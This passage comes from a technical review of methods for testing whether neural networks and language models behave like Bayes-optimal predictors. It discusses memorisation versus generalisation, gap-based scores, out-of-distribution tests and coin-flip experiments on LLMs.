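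Accuracy would have been a much worse measure. In one of these tasks, 55.0% of cells in the networks' generated sequences matched the true sequence, compared with 54.9% for the ideal predictor's random continuations. Guessing would match 50%, so an ideal learner would score only about five percentage points higher than one that learned nothing.

### Has the network memorised its training tasks?

When training reuses a limited set of tasks, an agent can memorise them and then work out which one it faces. Suppose the training coins have biases of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, an agent that memorised these biases forecasts 0.7000, while an agent that follows Laplace's rule, which can handle any coin, forecasts 0.6996. The two forecasts differ by less than 0.000001 bits. If a new coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, the memorising agent puts most of its weight on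 0.5 and the rest on 0.7, so it forecasts 0.516. Laplace's rule gives 0.600, and the difference grows to 0.02 bits.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared transformers with a memorising predictor and a generalising one. Each task was a linear relationship with eight hidden weights, and the transformer saw up to 16 noisy examples of it. The memorising predictor's prior covered only the training tasks. The generalising predictor used ridge regression, which is optimal when the weights follow a normal distribution. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely followed the memorising predictor's. With more tasks, it moved towards the generalising predictor's.

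The effect of extra training on the same tasks also changed at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, it made the network more like the memorising predictor, while above it the network became more like the generalising one, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues call this "non-Bayesian" because the network departs from the optimum for its actual training tasks.

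Rival predictors can also differ in the evidence they use. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. A fixed set of Markov chains generated the sequences, so the probabilities for the next symbol depended only on the current one. The paper compares the networks with four Bayes predictors. Two had memorised the chains and two could handle any chain. Within each pair, one predictor learned about the chain only from how often each symbol appeared, and the other learned about it from which symbols followed which.

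| Predictor | Prior | Evidence about the chain | When the transformer resembled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | All chains | Symbol frequencies | Early in training, for almost any number of chains |
| 1-Mem | Training chains | Symbol frequencies | Next, with fewer than about 94 chains |
| 2-Mem | Training chains | Pairs of symbols | Later, unless there were too many chains to memorise |
| 2-Gen | All chains | Pairs of symbols | After a sudden change, with more than about 94 chains |

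Sequence length determines whether a score on the training chains can distinguish these predictors. With 128 chains, 2-Mem came close to its best possible loss after about 100 symbols, enough to identify the chain. 2-Gen has to estimate each probability from the sequence itself, and its loss became comparable only at about 10,000 symbols. At that length, either predictor could produce a low loss on the training chains.

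Two predictors can have the same loss while making different forecasts. On 256-symbol sequences, 1-Mem did better than 2-Gen when there were few training chains and worse when there were many, so at some number in between their losses were equal. Gibson and colleagues therefore compared forecasts directly, giving equal weight to training chains and new ones. Still, with many chains, networks early in training looked similar to both 1-Gen and 1-Mem, because both predictors give forecasts close to uniform.

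They also intervened on a network that resembled 2-Mem. They took the output of its second attention layer on a sequence from one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then used the first chain's probabilities, which is much more direct evidence that it identifies a memorised chain than a low loss would be.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which strategy a network adopts. They treat training as a contest between the memorising predictor and the generalising one, with log odds in favour of memorising of

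$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K^{\beta}.$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, and fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' forecasts. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network generalises. With more training the difference in loss can outweigh the penalty, and the network starts to memorise. Adding tasks delays the switch. In three kinds of task, the formula's probabilities correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close the networks were to memorising.

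Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drifted towards memorising even with many tasks, which contradicts Raventós and colleagues. Gibson and colleagues' results suggest that their network never memorises above a limit of about 7,000 chains. But they estimated this limit by extrapolating from how long the switch to memorising took with fewer chains, so a very slow drift is hard to rule out. Either way, the same network can generalise at one point in training and memorise at another, so researchers have to test which it is doing when they score it.

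### The gap as a fraction of a rival's gap

All these cases have the same problem, which is that a gap in bits doesn't show how much a rival would have lost. The remedy is to divide by the rival's gap. Let $L$ be expected log loss, $B$ the Bayes-optimal predictor, $Q$ the agent and $R$ the best rival. Since the gap to Bayes is $G(Q)=L(Q)-L(B)$, the *fraction of the gap closed* is

$$F=1-\frac{G(Q)}{G(R)}=\frac{L(R)-L(Q)}{L(R)-L(B)}.$$

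The fraction of a rival's gap to Bayes-optimal performance that an agent closes is 1 for the Bayes-optimal predictor, 0 for an agent that matches the rival, and negative for one that does worse than the rival. On the 20-flip coin task, Mikulik and colleagues' networks closed 99.8% of the gap left by always answering ½, and 94% of the gap left by assuming a Beta(½, ½) prior.

*Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* (Orhan and Ma, 2017) uses a score of this kind. Orhan and Ma trained small networks on tasks from perception research, such as deciding whether two noisy signals have the same cause. For tasks with a choice of categories, they divided the average divergence between the true posterior and the network's output by the *mutual information* between the categories and the input. Mutual information is the average amount by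 which seeing the input reduces an ideal predictor's log loss. The resulting "fractional information loss" is 100% for an agent that ignores the input and guesses from the prior, and 0% for a perfect agent. It equals $1-F$ when the rival is the agent that guesses from the prior.

Guessing is an easy rival to beat, so Orhan and Ma also built harder ones. In most of their tasks, the best answer gives more weight to the more reliable inputs, but these rivals treated all inputs as equally reliable. For the category tasks, they chose the assumed reliability that gave the rival its lowest possible information loss. An untuned rival makes $F$ look better than it should. They also used enough noise that the rivals could not come close to the optimum.

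Researchers should report the fraction separately for different positions in the sequence. The table shows why, using an imaginary network whose gap on the uniform-prior coin is 0.001 bits at every position. Gaps are averages over histories, in bits.

| Flips seen | Gap of always ½ | Gap of Beta(½, ½) | Closed against ½ | Closed against Beta(½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.025 | 98.8% | 96% |
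| 4 | 0.173 | 0.014 | 99.4% | 93% |
| 20 | 0.247 | 0.0019 | 99.6% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.272 | 0.00014 | 99.6% | −616% |

The network looks excellent throughout when compared with an agent that always answers ½. Compared with an agent that has the wrong prior, it does well early on and very badly later, but only because the rival's gap has almost vanished by then while the network's small errors remain. When the rival's gap is smaller than the error in measuring the network's gap, the fraction $F$ is mostly noise, and that part of the test can't distinguish the network from the rival. It is therefore best to report the rival's gap next to $F$, and to add up the gaps across positions before dividing, because averaging the fractions would let the least informative positions dominate.

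Results also need to be separated by difficulty. If nine tenths of the test histories are easy for every rule, an average over all of them will hide how the agent performs on the rest. Sorting histories by how much the rival rule loses on them groups the informative ones.

The same fraction can also be computed for regret. In the two-pull bandit, Thompson sampling earns 97% of the optimal return but scores about −3.2 when the rival policy is to always take the safe option.

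### Testing where the rivals disagree

A low average gap is most convincing on histories where the rivals would give different forecasts. For the two coin priors, these are short histories and lopsided ones. A run of 100 heads has about a 1% probability under the uniform prior, so it would contribute little to an average, but it distinguishes the priors much better than 70 heads in 100 flips.

One of Orhan and Ma's experiments was designed this way. The network had to estimate a quantity from two noisy readings. In training, the two readings were always equally reliable, so giving them equal weight was close to optimal. In the test, one could be up to five times as reliable as the other, and the researchers made the readings disagree slightly, because every weighting gives the same answer when they agree. After only 50 training examples, the network still gave more weight to the more reliable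 reading, roughly as the optimal rule does. Its overall error was 10.9% above the optimum. Orhan and Ma attribute this partly to the network's architecture, which influences how it behaves outside its training conditions.

Raventós and colleagues tested transformers on tasks that lay between pairs of training tasks. Halfway between two memorised tasks, the memorising predictor does badly and ridge regression does not. A transformer trained on 32 tasks failed in the same way as the memorising predictor. With 1,024 training tasks, it did better than that predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. Wu, Wang and Yao's comparison with the one-step planner is a similar test for actions.

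If a test uses a task that could never occur under the training prior, nothing in training determines what the network should do there, so a failure doesn't mean that the network is far from Bayes-optimal on its own task family. Histories that are rare but possible under the prior make safer tests, because the Bayes-optimal forecast is still the right standard. New tasks are still useful for finding out which of two priors an agent acts on.

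### Can anyone list all the rivals?

One objection is that someone can always invent another rival rule that does slightly better than the ones already tested, which would lower $F$. Wurgaft and colleagues considered only two predictors in most of their analysis, and they list this restriction among their limitations. They say that other predictors, such as a constant forecast, fitted the networks poorly soon after training began.

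Their score shows what can go wrong. They measured *relative distance*, which is 0 for a network that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor. If $d$ is a distance between forecasts, $h$ is the network, and $G$ and $M$ are the two predictors, then

$$d_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right).$$

Suppose the generalising predictor forecasts 0.6, the memorising one forecasts 0.7, and the network forecasts 0.3. Taking $d$ as the difference between forecasts, the fraction is $(0.3-0.4)/0.1=-1$, so the relative distance is 0. The network looks like a perfect generaliser, even though its forecast is 0.3 below the generalising predictor's. Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances, which would reveal this error. A fraction of the gap closed would reveal it too, because it measures distance from the Bayes-optimal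 predictor itself.

The objection loses some of its force because one calculation can rule out infinitely many rivals. Take every predictor that uses only some summary $z$ of the history. The best forecast available to any of them is $B(\cdot\,|\,z)$, and the split of the gap into lost information and poor use of it means that each has a gap of at least

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(B(\cdot\,|\,h)\,\|\,B(\cdot\,|\,z)\big).$$

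Suppose $z$ is the last flip of the uniform-prior coin. After four flips, always answering ½ has a gap of 0.173 bits. The best prediction from the last flip alone gives a 2/3 probability that the next flip will match it, which reduces the gap by 0.082 bits to 0.091. Any agent with a smaller gap at that point must use more than the last flip. The denominator in Orhan and Ma's fractional information loss is the smallest gap possible when $z$ contains nothing, so an agent with a loss below 100% must use its input.

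This argument can't exclude a rival that uses all the evidence but combines it differently, such as an agent with another prior, so researchers have to choose rivals to suit the claim. To show that an agent learns from evidence, they should compare it with the best rule that doesn't. To show that it has learned a particular prior, they should compare it with an agent that updates correctly from a different one.

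Researchers can also tune a rival predictor to perform as well as possible before comparing it with the agent. Raventós and colleagues suspected that their transformer might be memorising its training tasks imprecisely, so they tested a predictor that replaced each memorised task with a small cloud of similar tasks. They chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. This doesn't rule out every imperfect memoriser, but anyone who still favours that explanation has to propose a specific one and test it on the same tasks.

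## Does the Bayes-optimal predictor also forecast how a network fails?

In several experiments, the Bayes-optimal predictor does forecast how a network fails, which is stronger evidence of Bayes-optimal behaviour than a small average gap. A small gap shows that a network matches the Bayes-optimal predictor on typical sequences from the training family, where some rival rules may do nearly as well. On sequences from a different source, the Bayes-optimal predictor makes mistakes because it is still based on the family and prior used in training. Researchers can calculate these mistakes before testing the network. If the network makes mistakes of the same kind and size, it probably relies on the same assumptions.

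Feder and Urbanke trained a small transformer on coins whose bias was 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, then tested it on a coin with a bias of 0.4. Tails soon outnumber heads, so the Bayes-optimal predictor becomes almost certain that the bias is 0.2, and more flips only make it more certain. Its regret against full knowledge approaches

$$0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.2}+0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.8}=0.151\text{ bits per flip}.$$

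After 256 flips, the network's regret was 0.130 bits. A network trained on uniform-prior coins had a regret of 0.003 bits on the same flips, so the larger regret comes from the two-bias prior. Training almost certainly never included such a sequence, because a coin of bias 0.4 gives about 102 heads in 256 flips, eight standard deviations above the average for a bias of 0.2.

The network matched the Bayes-optimal predictor less closely when the coin's bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. With this prior, the odds in favour of 0.8 are $4^{h-t}$ after $h$ heads and $t$ tails. At the change there are about 77 more tails than heads, and it takes roughly another 128 flips for the counts to even out. By then the Bayes-optimal predictor's regret averages 0.569 bits, and the network's was 0.598. But 28 flips earlier, the network's regret had been 0.174 bits lower than the Bayes-optimal predictor's.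 The network had moved away from the old bias sooner than its training prior justified.

### Sources with shared structure

Feder and Urbanke's other sources are Markov chains, so each token has a *row*, the list of probabilities for what follows it. A number called the *depth* controls which rows are likely. At depth 1, all rows are equally likely. Greater depths favour rows that put most of their probability on a few tokens.

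The *known encoding* source has 64 tokens. Each token stands for a pair of coordinates, and each coordinate takes one of eight values and follows its own chain. A predictor that uses this structure has to estimate 112 probabilities in each new sequence, while one that treats the tokens as a single chain has to estimate 4,032. The *hidden encoding* source has 16 tokens, and the table that maps tokens to pairs is new in every sequence.

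In the *shared base* source, all 64 rows are variations on one unknown list of token frequencies, the base law. What follows one token therefore gives information about what follows another. At depth 0, every row equals the base law. The *uniform base* source is a control in which the base law is known to be uniform. In the *mixture*, each sequence comes from one of the three 64-token families, and the predictor has to infer which.

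The table gives the largest gap to Bayes, in bits, at any tested position. Where there were two runs, it gives the worse one. The larger networks had four layers, except for the hidden encoding and shared base, where they had eight layers and four times as much training.

| Source | Two layers | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Known encoding | 0.124 | 0.049 |
| Hidden encoding | 0.13 | 0.025 |
| Uniform base | 0.087 | 0.041 |
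| Shared base | 0.220 | 0.007 |
| Mixture (first four tokens) | 0.020 | 0.008 |

The hidden encoding shows most clearly whether a network has found the structure. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayes-optimal predictor has a regret of 0.038 bits, while a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the 16 tokens as one chain has 0.124 bits. The two-layer networks scored 0.143 and 0.134 in two runs, slightly worse than the simpler predictor, so their scores give no evidence that they used the pairs. The eight-layer networks both scored 0.040.

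More training alone did not close the gap for the two-layer networks. In one run, training on four times as many sequences reduced it only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. For the eight-layer network, doubling the training reduced the gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits.

The ideal predictor's loss is also higher because it doesn't know the encoding. There are 259,459,200 distinct encodings, so this can add at most $\log_2$ of that number, or 27.95 bits, over the whole sequence. On average, it added 27.5 bits in total over 1,024 predictions. The eight-layer networks' gaps were largest after 256 tokens, and Feder and Urbanke suggest that at this point the evidence makes some encodings more likely than others but doesn't identify a single one.

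### Permuted labels

For the first test outside the training family, Feder and Urbanke took sequences from the known encoding source and randomly permuted the 64 labels, using one permutation per sequence. The new source is exactly as predictable as the old one for anyone who knows its probabilities. A predictor that treated the 64 labels as a single chain, with no preference among them, would do equally well on both. But a predictor that decodes each label with the training table gets pairs whose coordinates no longer follow separate chains.

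Suppose a source with four labels produces 00 and 01 at random with equal probability. The first digit is always 0 and the second is a fair coin flip, so the structure is easy to learn. If the labels 01 and 11 are swapped, the source produces 00 and 11 instead. A predictor that treats the digits separately then learns that each is 0 half the time, so it gives all four labels a probability of ¼ and loses 2 bits per token. Someone who knew the source would lose 1 bit. The extra loss never disappears, because the predictor can't represent the fact that the digits always agree.

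The general limit comes from the same comparison. Let $U$ and $V$ be the decoded coordinates of the current token, and $U'$ and $V'$ those of the next one. A predictor made of two separate chains forecasts $A(U'|U)\,B(V'|V)$, so its long-run average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 A(U'|U)]+\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 B(V'|V)].$$

By Gibbs' inequality, each term is lowest when $A$ and $B$ equal the true long-run conditional probabilities. The terms are then the conditional entropies $H(U'|U)$ and $H(V'|V)$, the average uncertainty about each coordinate given its own last value. The Bayes-optimal predictor approaches this best fit as its evidence grows. Someone who knows the source loses $H(U',V'|U,V)$, so the regret that remains is

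$$R_\infty=H(U'|U)+H(V'|V)-H(U',V'|U,V).$$

Adding and subtracting $H(U'|U,V)$ and $H(V'|U,V)$ turns this into three pieces of information:

$$R_\infty=I(U';V\,|\,U)+I(V';U\,|\,V)+I(U';V'\,|\,U,V).$$

The first two terms measure the information that each coordinate's current value provides about the other's next value. The last term measures the information that the two next values provide about each other, and in the four-label case it accounts for the whole bit.

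Feder and Urbanke calculated this limit from the test sources without using the network. It was 0.966 bits when both coordinates had depth 1 and 2.237 bits when both had depth 4. The next table compares the regret, in bits, of the two-layer network and the Bayes-optimal predictor after 1,024 tokens. It includes the test with new matrices, which is described below.

| Test source | Bayes, depth 1 | Network, depth 1 | Bayes, depth 4 | Network, depth 4 |
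|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.072 | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| Permuted labels | 1.039 | 1.040 | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| One new matrix | 0.153 | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Two new matrices | 0.238 | 0.241 | 0.417 | 0.416 |

At depth 4, permuting the labels raised the network's regret from 0.066 to 2.309 bits. The paper's abstract compares this with the limit of 2.237, but the fairer reference is 2.299, the ideal predictor's regret at the same point.

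This is strong evidence that the network predicts as if there were two separate chains. It is weaker evidence about the prior, because any sensible way of estimating two separate chains has the same limit. Early forecasts depend more on the prior, and the match was weaker there. After 32 tokens at depth 4, the two-layer network's regret was 0.209 bits above the ideal predictor's. With four-layer networks, the difference was 0.062 bits in both runs.

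### A source that changes midway

In the next test, one or both coordinates switched to a new matrix of probabilities after 256 tokens. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training family assumes that the source never changes, so it keeps pooling old and new tokens.

The Bayes-optimal predictor's extra regret should be twice as large when two coordinates change as when one does. Its forecast and the true probabilities both factor across the two coordinates, so its regret is the sum of the coordinates' regrets. Let $r_u$ be the expected regret from an unchanged coordinate and $r_c$ the expected regret from a changed one. The total is $2r_u$ with no change, $r_u+r_c$ with one and $2r_c$ with two. One change therefore adds $r_c-r_u$, and two changes add $2(r_c-r_u)$.

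At depth 4, the network's extra regret after 1,024 tokens was 0.173 bits for one new matrix and 0.350 for two. Feder and Urbanke's prediction of 0.345 for two matrices is twice the network's extra regret for one, so only the factor of two comes from the theory. They also point out that any predictor that treats the coordinates separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

The total regret is more informative. With two new matrices, the network's regret was 0.416 bits and the ideal predictor's was 0.417. A predictor that discarded the old tokens at the change would have done much better, because 768 tokens followed the change, and in a separate test at this depth the ideal predictor needed about 725 tokens from an unchanging source to reduce its regret to 0.1 bits. The network therefore had higher regret because it continued to predict as if the source had not changed. This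 is unlikely to be a general limit of transformers, since Genewein and colleagues' networks learned to infer such changes when their training sources contained them.

### New tokens and copying

Feder and Urbanke's other two tests stay within the training family but examine situations that an average would hide. One is a token's first appearance, when nothing earlier in the sequence shows what tends to follow it. In the shared base source, the rows of other tokens still give some information. At depth 1, after 64 tokens, the ideal predictor saves 0.799 bits compared with giving all 64 possible tokens equal probability, and an eight-layer network saved 0.793.

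In the uniform base source, other rows give no useful information, and equal probabilities are the right forecast. At depth 1, a network trained on that source was only 0.0004 bits worse than equal probabilities, while a rule that forecasts from token frequencies was 0.337 bits worse. This rule is a serious rival in the shared base source at low depth, but at depth 8 it was 0.211 bits worse than the ideal predictor, while the network was only 0.012 bits worse. The depth 8 figures come from 57 sequences, but the difference between the rule and the network is well beyond their standard errors.

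The last test concerns copying. When a token comes up again, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it before. To measure how much this helps a transformer, Feder and Urbanke trained a matching network on sequences with shuffled tokens, so that it could learn frequencies but not transitions. They then compared both networks on ordered sequences. At depth 3, after 64 tokens, using the order saved the transformer 0.263 bits and the Bayesian predictors 0.262 bits.

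At depth 0 the order carries no information, but at the start of a sequence a predictor has seen too few tokens to establish this. It will sometimes treat a chance repetition as a pattern, so the theory predicts a small loss. After 32 tokens the ideal predictor's loss was 0.031 bits, and the networks' losses were about twice that, at 0.067 and 0.061 bits. Feder and Urbanke tested only depths 0, 2 and 3, so the results don't show whether copying starts to help at the predicted depth.

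### Different beliefs behind the same forecast

Feder and Urbanke concede that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior. It is also unclear which beliefs to attribute to the network, because different priors can produce the same forecast. Before any flips, for example, the uniform prior and the prior on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 both give heads a probability of ½.

Aswadi and colleagues therefore look for a network's implicit beliefs about the hidden parameters. They give the network some flips, let it generate a long continuation one flip at a time, and record the frequency of heads in the completed sequence. They repeat this many times and treat the resulting frequencies as samples from the network's belief about the coin's bias. For a transformer trained on uniform-prior coins and given 5 heads and 27 tails, the distribution of these frequencies closely followed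 the correct posterior. With no initial flips, the procedure recovered the prior.

They argue that comparing predictions cannot establish that a network has the right prior and updates it correctly. This is true of single forecasts but too strong for predictions in general, since their own method uses only the network's forecasts. If the order of past flips never affects a network's predictions, de Finetti's theorem implies that its forecasts after every possible history completely determine its prior. Testing many varied histories, including some from outside the training family, therefore rules out many more alternative priors than testing a few typical ones.

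### Networks that avoid the predicted errors

The Bayes-optimal predictor's errors do not always match the network's. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear relationships with ten hidden weights. They scaled each set of weights to length 1, so every task is a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They trained each network only on tasks within a set angle of one fixed direction, a region called a cap.

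The Bayes-optimal estimate of the weights is an average of tasks inside the cap. An average of points on a sphere lies inside the sphere unless the points coincide, so the estimate cannot equal a task outside the cap. Goddard and colleagues treat the nearest task in the cap as the best estimate the Bayes-optimal estimator could give. For a cap of 120° and test tasks at least 175° from its centre, the nearest task in the cap is at least 55° away, which gives an average squared error of at least 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering 0.

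The networks did not make this error. With noiseless examples, those trained on caps of about 120° or more had low error over the whole sphere. A 120° cap covers 94% of a ten-dimensional sphere, but networks trained on 45° caps, which cover less than 1%, also had some success outside the cap they were trained on.

A likely reason is that training hardly rewarded the networks for using the prior when they had as many examples as the test gave them. Goddard and colleagues ran the test outside the cap with about 50 examples. Ten noiseless examples are enough to determine ten weights exactly, so by then ordinary least squares solves every task, inside the cap or outside it. Knowing where the cap ends can help a network that has seen fewer than ten, and networks trained on small caps did beat least squares when they had few examples.

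In Feder and Urbanke's known encoding source, by contrast, assuming two separate chains still helps after 1,024 tokens, because that is far too few to estimate 4,032 probabilities. This suggests that a network will share an ideal predictor's mistake when the assumption behind the mistake was still useful at the same stage of a training sequence. The two-bias coins fit this explanation less well, because the network still largely followed its prior after a hundred flips, when simple counting would nearly always have shown which bias was right.

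### The transfer test in perception research

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they found that people combine uncertain cues almost as well as an ideal Bayesian observer. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argued that near-ideal performance is a necessary but weak test of Bayesian inference, because a quite different process can perform as well. They proposed testing *transfer*, or whether people who have learned a task adapt correctly when part of it changes.

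Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, explain the idea with a learner that keeps a separate table of responses for each combination of prior and cue. With enough feedback, it responds almost optimally to every combination it has met. When a noisier cue appears, a Bayesian observer who can see how noisy it is should immediately rely on it less, whereas the table learner needs feedback on the new combination before it can adjust.

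In their experiment, people had to find a hidden octopus on a screen. Eight scattered dots gave a noisy cue to its position, and people could also learn where octopuses of each colour tended to hide. After three blocks of trials, the researchers introduced dots that were twice as scattered as the widest seen so far. For the colour with the narrower range of hiding places, an ideal observer would cut the weight on the dots from 0.47 to 0.18, but people showed no significant reduction. In a second experiment, the researchers told people that one colour's hiding places varied more than the other's. These people gave the new dots less weight, but still far more than an ideal observer would.

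Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, point out that someone can fail to match the ideal because they have misjudged the prior or the noise, even if they combine them correctly. To account for this, the researchers estimate each person's own prior and noise level and calculate how much the weight on the cue should change given those estimates. Their *transfer score* is the actual change divided by that amount, so 1 is perfect transfer and 0 is none. When people met a new combination of a familiar prior and a familiar cue, they averaged 0.59 if they had learned the two priors one after the other and 0.46 if they had learned them together, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, people adapted better to a cue whose noise lay between the levels they had practised with than to one outside that range.

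Feder and Urbanke's tests on permuted and changing sources differ from the perception experiments, where the ideal observer is still right after the change and success means performing well. With permuted labels, the ideal predictor is wrong, so a network succeeds if it is wrong by the same amount. Orhan and Ma's test of networks on readings of unequal reliability is closer to the perception experiments. Unlike Lin and colleagues, Feder and Urbanke make no allowance for a network that has learned a slightly different prior. Their reference always uses the true training prior, so such a network would show a gap even if it updated its own prior perfectly.

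## How are language models scored when nobody knows their prior?

Some researchers choose a prior and measure how far a model's forecasts are from those of the Bayes-optimal predictor for that prior. This distance is easy to compute but hard to interpret, since a large distance may mean that the model updates badly or that it started from a different prior. Other researchers test for properties that every Bayesian predictor of a certain kind must have, whatever its prior.

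Lin and colleagues dealt with this problem in people by estimating each person's own prior. With forecasts alone, even that may not settle the matter. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 3/4 after one flip that landed heads, while the reference for a uniform prior says 2/3. The model might have the prior Beta(½, ½) and update on it correctly. It might also have the uniform prior and wrongly count every flip twice. After $h$ heads in $t$ flips, the two explanations predict

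$$\frac{h+\tfrac12}{t+1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2h+1}{2t+2},$$

which are the same number. No sequence of flips could show whether this model has an unusual prior or a faulty way of updating.

### Any predictor is Bayesian for some prior

One option is to give each model whatever prior fits it best, but then any model can count as Bayesian. For example, a forecaster who always expects the rarer side to catch up might give heads a probability of $(\text{tails}+1)/(t+2)$ after $t$ flips. Its probabilities for two flips are 1/6 for heads-heads, 1/3 for heads-tails, 1/3 for tails-heads and 1/6 for tails-tails. These four numbers can serve as a prior in which each whole sequence is a hypothesis. If the first flip is heads, Bayes' rule eliminates the last two sequences and leaves heads-heads and heads-tails in the ratio 1 to 2. The posterior predictive probability of heads is therefore 1/3,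 the same as the forecaster's.

The same construction works for any predictor and any length of sequence, because multiplying the step-by-step probabilities always gives a probability for each whole sequence. A language model produces text one token at a time, so it defines a distribution over whole sequences and is trivially Bayesian with respect to that distribution.

The claim rules out some behaviour only if the prior is restricted. For coin flips, a natural restriction is *exchangeability*, which means that all sequences with the same number of heads and tails are equally probable. The forecaster above violates this because it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/8 and heads-tails-heads 1/6. By de Finetti's theorem, a predictor that treats an unlimited series of flips as exchangeable acts as if the coin had a fixed unknown bias drawn from some prior. Choosing one particular prior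 as the reference is a much stronger restriction.

### Coin flips and a discount on old evidence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models from the Gemma, Phi, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE families, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They asked each model to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and compared the probabilities it gave "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling the models how often the coin landed heads had little effect on those without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%.

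Examples in the prompt worked better. Three flips brought the forecasts much closer to the coin's bias, although even a hundred left a gap. Larger models were no better at this, and in the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model mostly did worse than the smaller ones. The distances seem to be measured from the coin's actual bias, so part of each would remain even for an ideal learner. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, the Bayes-optimal predictor with a uniform prior is off by an average of 0.12 after three flips.

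Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updating and that most of their deviation comes from poor priors, but their next experiment makes this doubtful. They showed the models 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, then 50 flips of one that lands heads 25% of the time, and fitted a modified updating rule to the forecasts. The rule keeps a running count for heads, $\alpha$, and another for tails, $\beta$, and multiplies both by a discount factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip. The forecast for heads is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin with a fixed bias. When $\gamma<1$, the total weight of all past flips cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

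| Model | Fitted $\gamma$ | Greatest total weight, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |

Gupta and colleagues call this "a slight discount factor", but only the values near 0.9 could be called slight. With a factor of 0.31, the latest flip alone accounts for 69% of the forecast once the starting counts have faded. The forecast for heads would then be at least 0.69 after any head and at most 0.31 after any tail, even if the previous fifty flips had all gone the other way, and no prior on a fixed bias produces that behaviour.

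Someone whose prior was that each flip tends to repeat the last one would make similar forecasts even if they updated perfectly. Some discounting, though milder, would be sensible in this experiment, because the bias changed halfway through. So the fitted values rule out a Bayesian who believes in a fixed bias, but we can't tell from them whether the models update incorrectly or start from odd assumptions about coins.

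*BayesBench* (2026), by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, repeated the coin task with seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models saw 100 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, one flip per turn of a conversation. Forecasts usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But small models' forecasts tended to stay too close to ½, and larger models' forecasts often went too far towards 0 or 1.

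A slightly wrong prior hardly matters after 100 flips, so it can't explain a large overshoot. With 75 heads, the uniform prior gives a forecast of 0.745. A Beta prior would have to add at least 400 imaginary heads to reach 0.95, and its forecasts would then be badly wrong for the coin that favours tails. But a prior that allows only biases of 0.05 and 0.95 would overshoot in both directions. The fair coin would help test that explanation, because an agent with this prior would jump between extremes whenever the lead switched between heads and tails.

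Models, especially small ones, also gave visibly different forecasts when they received the same flips in a single prompt instead of over many turns. A prior about coins cannot explain this difference, because the evidence about the coin was identical.

### Do models use what they infer?

Samanta and colleagues also tested whether models can infer a hidden variable and then use it to make a prediction. In a film-rating task, the prompt described four types of user by their average rating for each film. The model then saw 50 ratings from a new user, with titles and genres replaced by neutral labels. It had to say which type the user was and predict the user's rating of another film. The table gives the average total variation distance from the Bayesian reference.

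| Model | Type of user | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |

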